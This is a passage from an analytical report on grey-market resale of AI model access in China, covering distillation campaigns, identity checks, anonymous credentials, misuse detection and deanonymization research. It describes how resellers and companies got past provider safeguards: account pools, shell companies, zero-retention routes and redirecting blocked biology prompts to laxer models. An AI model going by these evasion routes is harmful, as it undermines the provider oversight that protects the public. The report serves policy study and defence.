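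A limit on model tokens might have worked better than a limit on messages. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion model tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 6 to 17 million per account. A person who asks 22 short questions a day would use far fewer.

Anthropic's September report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with nearly 3 million on the busiest day. They came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account that day. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or five to six per account per day. A limit of 100 per account per day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day but would not have affected Moonshot's average account.

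When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies, so several AI companies were apparently using the same reseller networks.

### Who buys, and at what price

Most buyers are not trying to train a model. Qian lists professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and businesses who want better models than they can officially get in China, or lower prices. Distillation may still make up much of the traffic, because one AI company can send as many requests as thousands of hobbyists.

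The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, from October 2026, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one person who works there, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026), which appeared that November in the national security law publication Lawfare, repeats this count. It adds that resellers advertise publicly and take payment in yuan, and argues that the American government already has the tools to go after them.

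안 reports The Information's estimate that China has thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. The range is too wide to show how big the market is, but even thousands would be too many for a provider to pursue one by one.

Qian found that resellers typically charge one yuan for usage that officially costs a dollar. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Discounts generally range from 70% to 90%, and the cheapest resellers in Lenhard's investigation offered even larger ones.

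Resellers could not offer such prices if they paid the official rate. Anthropic's largest advertised discount on prepaid usage is 30% ($700 for $1,000 of credit), according to its *Buy usage bundles*. A reseller that bought this bundle and charged 14 cents on the dollar would lose $560. Large businesses may negotiate bigger discounts, but probably not 86%.

Part of the gap comes from the farmed credits, stolen cards and resold subscriptions described earlier. A reseller can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or earn extra by selling its customers' conversations.

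### Paying for one model and getting another

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such services deliver what they sell. They first found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they bought access to eight models from each of three popular services. They sent each model a set of questions that models tend to answer in recognisably different ways, and compared the answers with those of known models.

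Eleven of the 24 failed this test. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, and one of them charged the full official price of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on six connections they set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, they would expect fewer than one wrong flag in 24, so most of the 11 failures were probably real.

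Passing the test did not guarantee good answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of a set of medical exam questions right through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones, even though their answers to the identification questions matched the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unofficial services had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. The more expensive offers were no more accurate.

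Qian describes this as an audit of 17 services, but the researchers tested only three, and none of the models was Claude. The failure rate may be quite different among the resellers in Qian's study. Even so, substitution makes the advertised prices hard to interpret. If a reseller charges 14 cents for a dollar of usage but sends only 40% of it to the promised model, its customers pay 35 cents for each dollar of usage of that model.

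### Do stricter checks work?

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026, but resellers still offer access to Claude. Uren (2026) predicts in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the market will adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. Qian similarly argues that each new barrier has created a business in getting around it. On this view, stricter checks mostly burden honest users.

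The size of the campaigns seems to support this view. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by three companies combined. It attributed more than nine times as many to Alibaba alone between May and July, after the checks had begun. But Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation, and it was asking only some users for a document, so these figures cannot show what would have happened if it had checked everyone.

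The opposite view is that checks work by making resale more expensive and less reliable, even if they never end it. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often complain of sudden suspensions, and that Anthropic bans accounts it suspects of being in China more aggressively than other American providers do. According to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), resellers have responded to tighter controls by setting up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. Setting up a company takes more work than buying a phone code, which suggests that the easier routes had become less dependable, though resellers may also have chosen it as a better way to get large amounts of usage.

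Comparing resellers' prices before and after April 2026 would help to decide between these views, but the available figures do not allow it. Qian published in May and Lenhard in June, so both sets of prices appeared after the checks began. Uren and 안 give similar discounts in July and October, but both repeat Qian's figures. Zhang and colleagues recorded some prices at or above the official rate in late 2025, but these come from different services and do not include Claude, so they are little evidence that resale became much cheaper as checks became stricter.

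Even a good series of prices might not show much, because a reseller can spread the cost of a check over everything it sells from an account. Suppose a verified identity costs $50 and the account's subscription allows $4,000 of usage a month, as in the earlier example. If the account lasts a month, the check adds only 1.25 cents per dollar of usage. If the provider closes the account after three days, the reseller gets $400 of usage and the check adds 12.5 cents per dollar, almost as much as the 14 cents that customers typically pay. A reseller might also hide the extra cost by substituting cheaper models more often.

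Identity checks should therefore hurt resellers who farm small free credits much more than those who resell large subscriptions.

An AI company that wants training data can pay more than either. Verifying the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost about $6,200 at the average American price for a phone code. At $50 each, the accounts would have cost $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. That is a serious expense, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that trains large AI models.

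Anthropic now tries to aim its checks at resellers. When its systems detect signs of resale, Anthropic can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they don't. This works only if Anthropic can recognise resale. It has also tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts.

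### What anonymous methods change

A quota per person limits how much a reseller can get from each identity it buys. If each person could get only one anonymous credential, good for 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 people on its busiest day. Qian reports that iris scans taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya for the identity scheme World sold for under $30 on the black market. At $25 each, 30,000 credentials would cost $750,000. Alibaba could afford that, but it would also have to recruit 30,000 people.

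However, a quota of 100 would also hinder honest programmers, whose AI agents may send several hundred requests a day. If the provider raised it to 1,000, Alibaba would need only 3,000 people, at a cost of $75,000. Charging for model tokens would avoid the need for a single limit, but it would not stop anyone who could pay.

Unlinkability helps resellers because it hides the signs that many accounts belong together. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. CNAS, an American think tank, groups such evidence into four kinds: what the prompts contain, who is asking, which network they use and how they behave over time. Anonymous tokens hide who is asking, and the user can also hide her network address. Without a way to link requests, the provider cannot track anyone's behaviour over time.

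A single prompt may look harmless. In an example from Anthropic, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. This became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. With unlinkable tokens, Anthropic could still notice many similar prompts, but could not tell how many people had sent them.

Resellers would also no longer need to spread their traffic thinly across many accounts. Moonshot sent about 30,000 requests a day through 5,380 accounts, perhaps partly so that each account would look ordinary. If nobody could link the requests, Moonshot could use every credential up to its limit without attracting attention. With a quota of 100 requests a day per credential, it would need only 300 credentials. The anonymous system would therefore have made its campaign easier, unless each credential was nearly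 18 times as hard to get as an account.

A pseudonym that lasts a month would preserve some of the evidence of resale. If questions about a virus, a dating app and a tax return came from the same pseudonym within an hour, the provider could suspect that several people were sharing the account. It still could not tell that one reseller was paying for 500 such pseudonyms.

Providers already face a similar problem when customers use their models through cloud companies. CNAS points out that Amazon promises not to share its customers' prompts and answers with the models' developers. This protects honest businesses, but it may prevent Anthropic from noticing distillation on Amazon's servers. When a campaign splits its requests among several cloud companies, each company sees only part of the campaign.

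Anonymous access would probably not reduce demand for resellers by much. Most of the buyers in Qian's study want a lower price or a model unavailable in China, and a privacy-preserving check provides neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics and joint projects in which collaborators in supported countries send the requests. This could draw some researchers away from resellers without requiring providers to open their services to everyone in China.

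### What buyers give away

A customer who uses a reseller may be anonymous to the provider, but the reseller can read and keep every question, answer and piece of code. In May, Qian could not confirm rumours that resellers were selling these records. In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. Intermediaries through which people had reached Claude had saved the conversations and sold them.

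Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. This is an inference, but it would explain why an AI company might sell its competitors' models. If the conversations are valuable enough, a reseller can afford to sell access at a loss. Nobody has published what the conversations sell for, so it is unclear how much of the typical discount is funded by selling them.

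Qian reports that Chinese developers warn resellers could also use the records for fraud or blackmail. A customer would have little chance of getting compensation. Zhang and colleagues studied 17 services and found that individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 have since closed.

Some people lost their privacy without using a reseller. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its own chatbot, Kimi, to Claude. One engineer thought he was working with Kimi when he revealed internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Anthropic could describe these conversations only because they had reached its servers, which means the users had unknowingly exposed their secrets to a second company.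 안 notes that China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies named in the September report and then focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded its users' requests.

People who pass identity checks for resellers face a longer-lasting risk. Qian warns that criminals could reuse their face scans to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people scanned to deal with the legal consequences.

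## Detecting misuse when users cannot be linked

Providers catch resellers by noticing what thousands of requests have in common, and many other abusers by reviewing what one account has asked over weeks or months. An abuser can spread a harmful task over many requests that each look innocent. If each request seems to come from a different user, the provider can't recognize the larger task. But honest users may want to keep the same history private, because it can combine details about their health, work and family in one record. How much detection a provider would lose without that history depends on how often misuse is visible within a single conversation.

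### What one conversation reveals

The case of a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau is one of the better arguments for keeping user histories. The manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", but together they showed someone getting around European trade controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers. However, the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way to evade those controls, and any one of them could have revealed it even without a user history.

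Sometimes the harm lies outside the conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. During two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app. In a few exchanges the model's reasoning referred to the harm, but the scale of the fraud is visible only when someone links the studio's many throwaway accounts.

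Other investigations start from one request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, and a military institute was to carry it out. That request was enough for Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic could hardly have found the platform without linking accounts.

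People who run propaganda campaigns often describe them to the model. In October 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts whose users ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation whose members had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. A provider can detect an operation from one such report, without any account history.

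Tips from outside the provider also help detect misuse. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation of a scam network in Cambodia that was prompted by a lead from WhatsApp. A provider without account histories could still search for a known scam message in any prompts it had stored. It might find the request that produced the message, but not the same person's later requests.

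These reports cover only abusers who were caught, and they seldom say which clue came first. Account histories are also incomplete because abusers may use several companies' models for different parts of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Still, the cases suggest that unlinkability would hurt investigations more than initial detection. A provider would often still see a warning sign but would struggle to find out what else the person had done.

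### Choosing how much to link

A provider does not have to choose between full accounts and complete unlinkability. Suppose a user sends 200 requests in a month, in 40 conversations of five requests each. The number of pairs of requests that the provider can connect gives a rough measure of what it can see:

| What the provider links | What it sees in the month | Pairs it can connect |
|---|---|---|
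| Nothing | 200 separate requests | 0 |
| Each conversation | 40 groups of five | 400 |
| One pseudonym per provider and month | One group of 200 | 19,900 |
| A full account | The same group, joined to earlier months and often a name | 19,900, plus pairs with earlier months |

Suppose ten of the 200 requests belong to a harmful project. Each looks harmless on its own, and an investigator would need to see at least three of them together to recognise the project.

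If the provider links no requests, it never sees three of them together. It can still refuse individual requests that are plainly harmful, and all it learns about an honest user is what each message contains. This option suits one-off tasks, such as translating a paragraph, but not chats, because the provider can connect a chat's messages anyway.

Linking the requests within each conversation lets a filter detect when a discussion moves towards something dangerous. But if the ten requests fall at random among the 40 conversations, the chance that any conversation contains three of them is only about 3%. The chance is much higher for a careless abuser who keeps related questions together. An honest user's 40 conversations remain unlinked to each other.

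With a monthly pseudonym, the provider can link all ten requests and block the abuser until the month ends. It can also link everything an honest user wrote that month, which may be enough to identify her. It has to start again the next month. Over a year, 12 monthly pseudonyms link only about 8% of the pairs of requests that one account would.

A full account also lets the provider detect misuse spread over many months. If the ten requests arrived one a month, each would appear under a different monthly pseudonym. But with full accounts, the provider also holds years of an honest user's questions, often linked to a name or payment card.

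A provider that gives up accounts may start linking people in less visible ways. Cloudflare explains that websites already tell visitors apart by network address, browser type and other "fingerprints". This mostly works, but websites are more likely to block people who use a VPN to hide their address, which penalizes those who care most about privacy. An openly declared pseudonym would be fairer to them.

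The choice can also depend on what the user wants to do. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and some retention of data. As with hacking tools, the case for these checks is strong when the same question could come from a vaccine developer or a weapons programme, but much weaker when someone asks about a rash. Requiring a monthly pseudonym for ordinary use and a full account for the riskiest capabilities would preserve most of the detection in the cases above without giving the provider a permanent record of everybody.

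### Identity escrow

Identity escrow keeps a user anonymous to the provider but lets a third party, the trustee, identify her under set conditions. When she enrols, the trustee records her identity and gives her a signing key. Her signatures prove that she has enrolled, but only the trustee can tell which signatures are hers.

Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues (2026), in *Lacan*, designed a system of this kind for anonymous networks. A website first publishes a "contract", a rule that any computer can apply to a message to get a yes or no answer. The user's software signs once at the start of a session and sends its messages through a chain of relays. If a message breaks the contract, the website passes it to the trustee, who has to establish four links:

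- **Message to packet.** The trustee decrypts the packet (the unit of data that carried the message) and confirms that it contains the message.
- **Packet to path.** The relays report whether they forwarded the packet, and the trustee accepts the majority's answer.
- **Path to session.** The trustee traces the chain of relays back to the session that created it.
- **Session to person.** The trustee opens the session's signature and learns who made it.

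The early steps stop a website from framing an innocent user with an invented message. According to Takada and colleagues, several older designs allowed such framing because they let a website report a whole session without identifying a particular packet.

The trustee can also give the website a way to recognise the offender's other sessions. This may be more useful to an AI provider than a name. The provider could ban her and examine what else she had asked, as Anthropic did after the chikungunya request, without learning who she was.

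Designs differ in whom they trust with the key. In the earlier systems that Takada and colleagues compare, the key holder may be a judge, a law enforcement agency, an auditor or the user's own internet company. A dissident has little reason to trust her own country's police with the key. A court abroad would be safer for her, though probably slower in an emergency. Five organisations could also share the key, so that three would have to agree to use it. If each had a 5% chance of being corrupt (an invented figure), and these chances were independent, the risk of a corrupt majority would be about 0.1%. But the chances would not be independent if one government could give orders to all five.

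Deciding what triggers unmasking is harder for AI than for a network. Takada and colleagues exclude rules that are ambiguous or depend on a secret. A public list of forbidden words would meet these criteria, but it would flag toxicologists as well as poisoners. A provider's secret classifier would be excluded, and publishing it would let abusers test their prompts against it. People would therefore have to judge the flagged requests. If a provider received a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in a million, reviewers would have to check 1,000 innocent cases every day. A rule that applies to single messages also never catches someone like the procurement manager when they only ask for quotes.

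Supporters can reasonably say that escrow deters people who would misuse complete anonymity, while everyone else stays anonymous to the provider. It could also help find someone planning violence. However, the trustee is technically able to open any signature, including those of people who have broken no rule, and a stolen key could expose everyone who had ever used the system. Professional abusers have less to fear because they can pay stand-ins to verify their accounts, and unmasking such an account would reveal the stand-in. Escrow therefore works best against amateurs who enrol as themselves, and it puts journalists and dissidents at the greatest risk.

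### How anonymous users give themselves away

A user who presents an anonymous token and hides her network address can still give herself away by how she uses the service.

Encryption does not hide the size and timing of the data that a chatbot sends. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether somebody watching the connection, such as an internet company or a government, could use these patterns to recognise a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with over 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the encrypted answers apart. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations about the topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

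This attack reveals a topic but no name, though an internet company usually knows its customer's name already. McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences, including adding random padding to the data, and each reduced the leak but did not stop it. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures. *NetEcho* (2025) examines six similar leaks across seven common ways of running a chat service.

Shared caches create another leak. A server may store the results of processing the start of a prompt so that it can respond faster when another prompt begins the same way. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, omarespejel described a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, that let response times reveal whether two requests shared as few as eight model tokens at the start. Given one matching and one non-matching request, an observer could use the timing to identify the matching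 one about 99% of the time. The provider can read the prompts anyway, so the greater danger is that another customer could test whether somebody had recently sent a particular text. The developers have fixed this flaw, but omarespejel warns that any shared cache leaks this way unless its designers take specific precautions.

Writing style can identify people even in short prompts. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users, with a median length of 98 characters. They trained software on most of each user's prompts and tested whether it could identify who wrote the rest. It identified the right person 64.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. After another program completely reworded the prompts, the software was still right 42.9% of the time.

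That result overstates the risk to privacy, because the software was choosing from a list known to include the author. When it had to decide whether a writer was on the list, its error rate was about 42% for both listed and unlisted writers. Repeated prompts may also have made authors easier to identify. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found that many near-identical prompts in a later version of the same collection came from bots, and removed them. Patel and colleagues list no filter for such prompts.

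In a more realistic test, Pham and colleagues treated the oldest three-quarters of two collections of conversations as coming from known accounts and the newest quarter as anonymous. They matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar known ones, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They set the threshold for a match so that the software would wrongly link no more than 10% of people it had never seen before to a known account. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for roughly 50–75% of programmers and up to about 10% of general chat users.

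This is a weak way to identify chat users. If 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers switched to anonymous access, the provider might correctly name 100 of the known users and wrongly name 100 of the strangers. For programmers, it would correctly name 500 to 750 and wrongly name 100 strangers, but these figures are uncertain because the test included only about 30 known programmers. Removing personal details and rewriting the prompts in a more uniform style made hardly any difference. A person counted as identified if just one conversation revealed who she was, so a defence has to work in every conversation.

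The software could also group anonymous conversations by author. Its groupings were far from perfect but much better than chance. A provider could therefore link some of the conversations that tokens are meant to keep separate, and might do so to investigate abuse or to profile honest users.

Sometimes the content is enough to find a person's real name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person 25 times, at $1 to $4 per profile. These people had not tried to hide, so the agent would probably do worse with cautious users. But it also appeared to identify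 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after partly redacting them.

At that price, investigating 1,000 pseudonyms would cost no more than $4,000. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes how harmless details accumulated across conversations can narrow down who a person is. Short-lived pseudonyms are preferable for this reason, since a month of requests contains far more of these details than one conversation. Changing pseudonyms each month helps less if the user keeps writing about the same unusual job.

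### What relays and sealed hardware hide

A network relay hides a user's address, but the provider still reads every prompt, so a relay does little to counter the methods used in the experiments with writing style and content. The relay may also be able to read the prompts, and Pham and colleagues note that users have no formal proof that the relay handles their prompts properly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running such relays inside trusted execution environments, the sealed areas of a processor that STAR uses to check credentials.

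A chain of relays can also split up information so that each has only part of it. In onion routing, which Tor uses, each relay removes one layer of encryption, so a packet looks different at each step. Someone who can watch both ends may still match the traffic by its timing. omarespejel cites an experiment that did this for Tor with about 96% accuracy.

Confidential computing puts the AI model itself inside the sealed hardware. The processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and the user's device checks this statement before encrypting a prompt that only that software can decrypt. The model processes the prompt and generates its answer inside the sealed hardware, so the provider's staff should not be able to see either. Pham and colleagues list existing systems, including ones from Apple, Google and Meta, but note that this protection covers only certain models and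 providers. Computing directly on encrypted prompts would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it still takes too much computation for normal use.

Sealed hardware does not hide the user's network address or the size and timing of her traffic. A user who wants to hide both her location and her questions therefore also needs a relay, and a provider that serves her through both sees almost nothing.

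The provider can still filter content if the filter also runs inside the sealed area, where it can read prompts and refuse them if necessary without revealing anything to the provider's staff. But the staff then cannot investigate a suspicious request, look for a message that WhatsApp has reported or check whether a refusal was a mistake. They also have fewer real examples for improving the filter.

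The platform behind the chikungunya request used a service with zero data retention, meaning that customers' prompts are not kept, to hide its users' content. Anthropic's classifier still blocked the dangerous requests. But after Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that also offered zero data retention. The platform's developer also redirected biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models.

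A provider could recover some control by having the filter report warnings, but not prompts, under each user's monthly pseudonym. Counting warnings could also protect honest users from being banned for a single filter error. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one request in 10,000, and each of a million honest users sends 200 requests a month. If one warning led to a ban, the provider would wrongly ban about 20,000 people a month. Waiting for a second warning would reduce that to about 200 if the errors were independent. The errors would not be independent for a toxicologist whose ordinary work might trigger the filter every day, and she would have to show somebody her prompts to clear herself.
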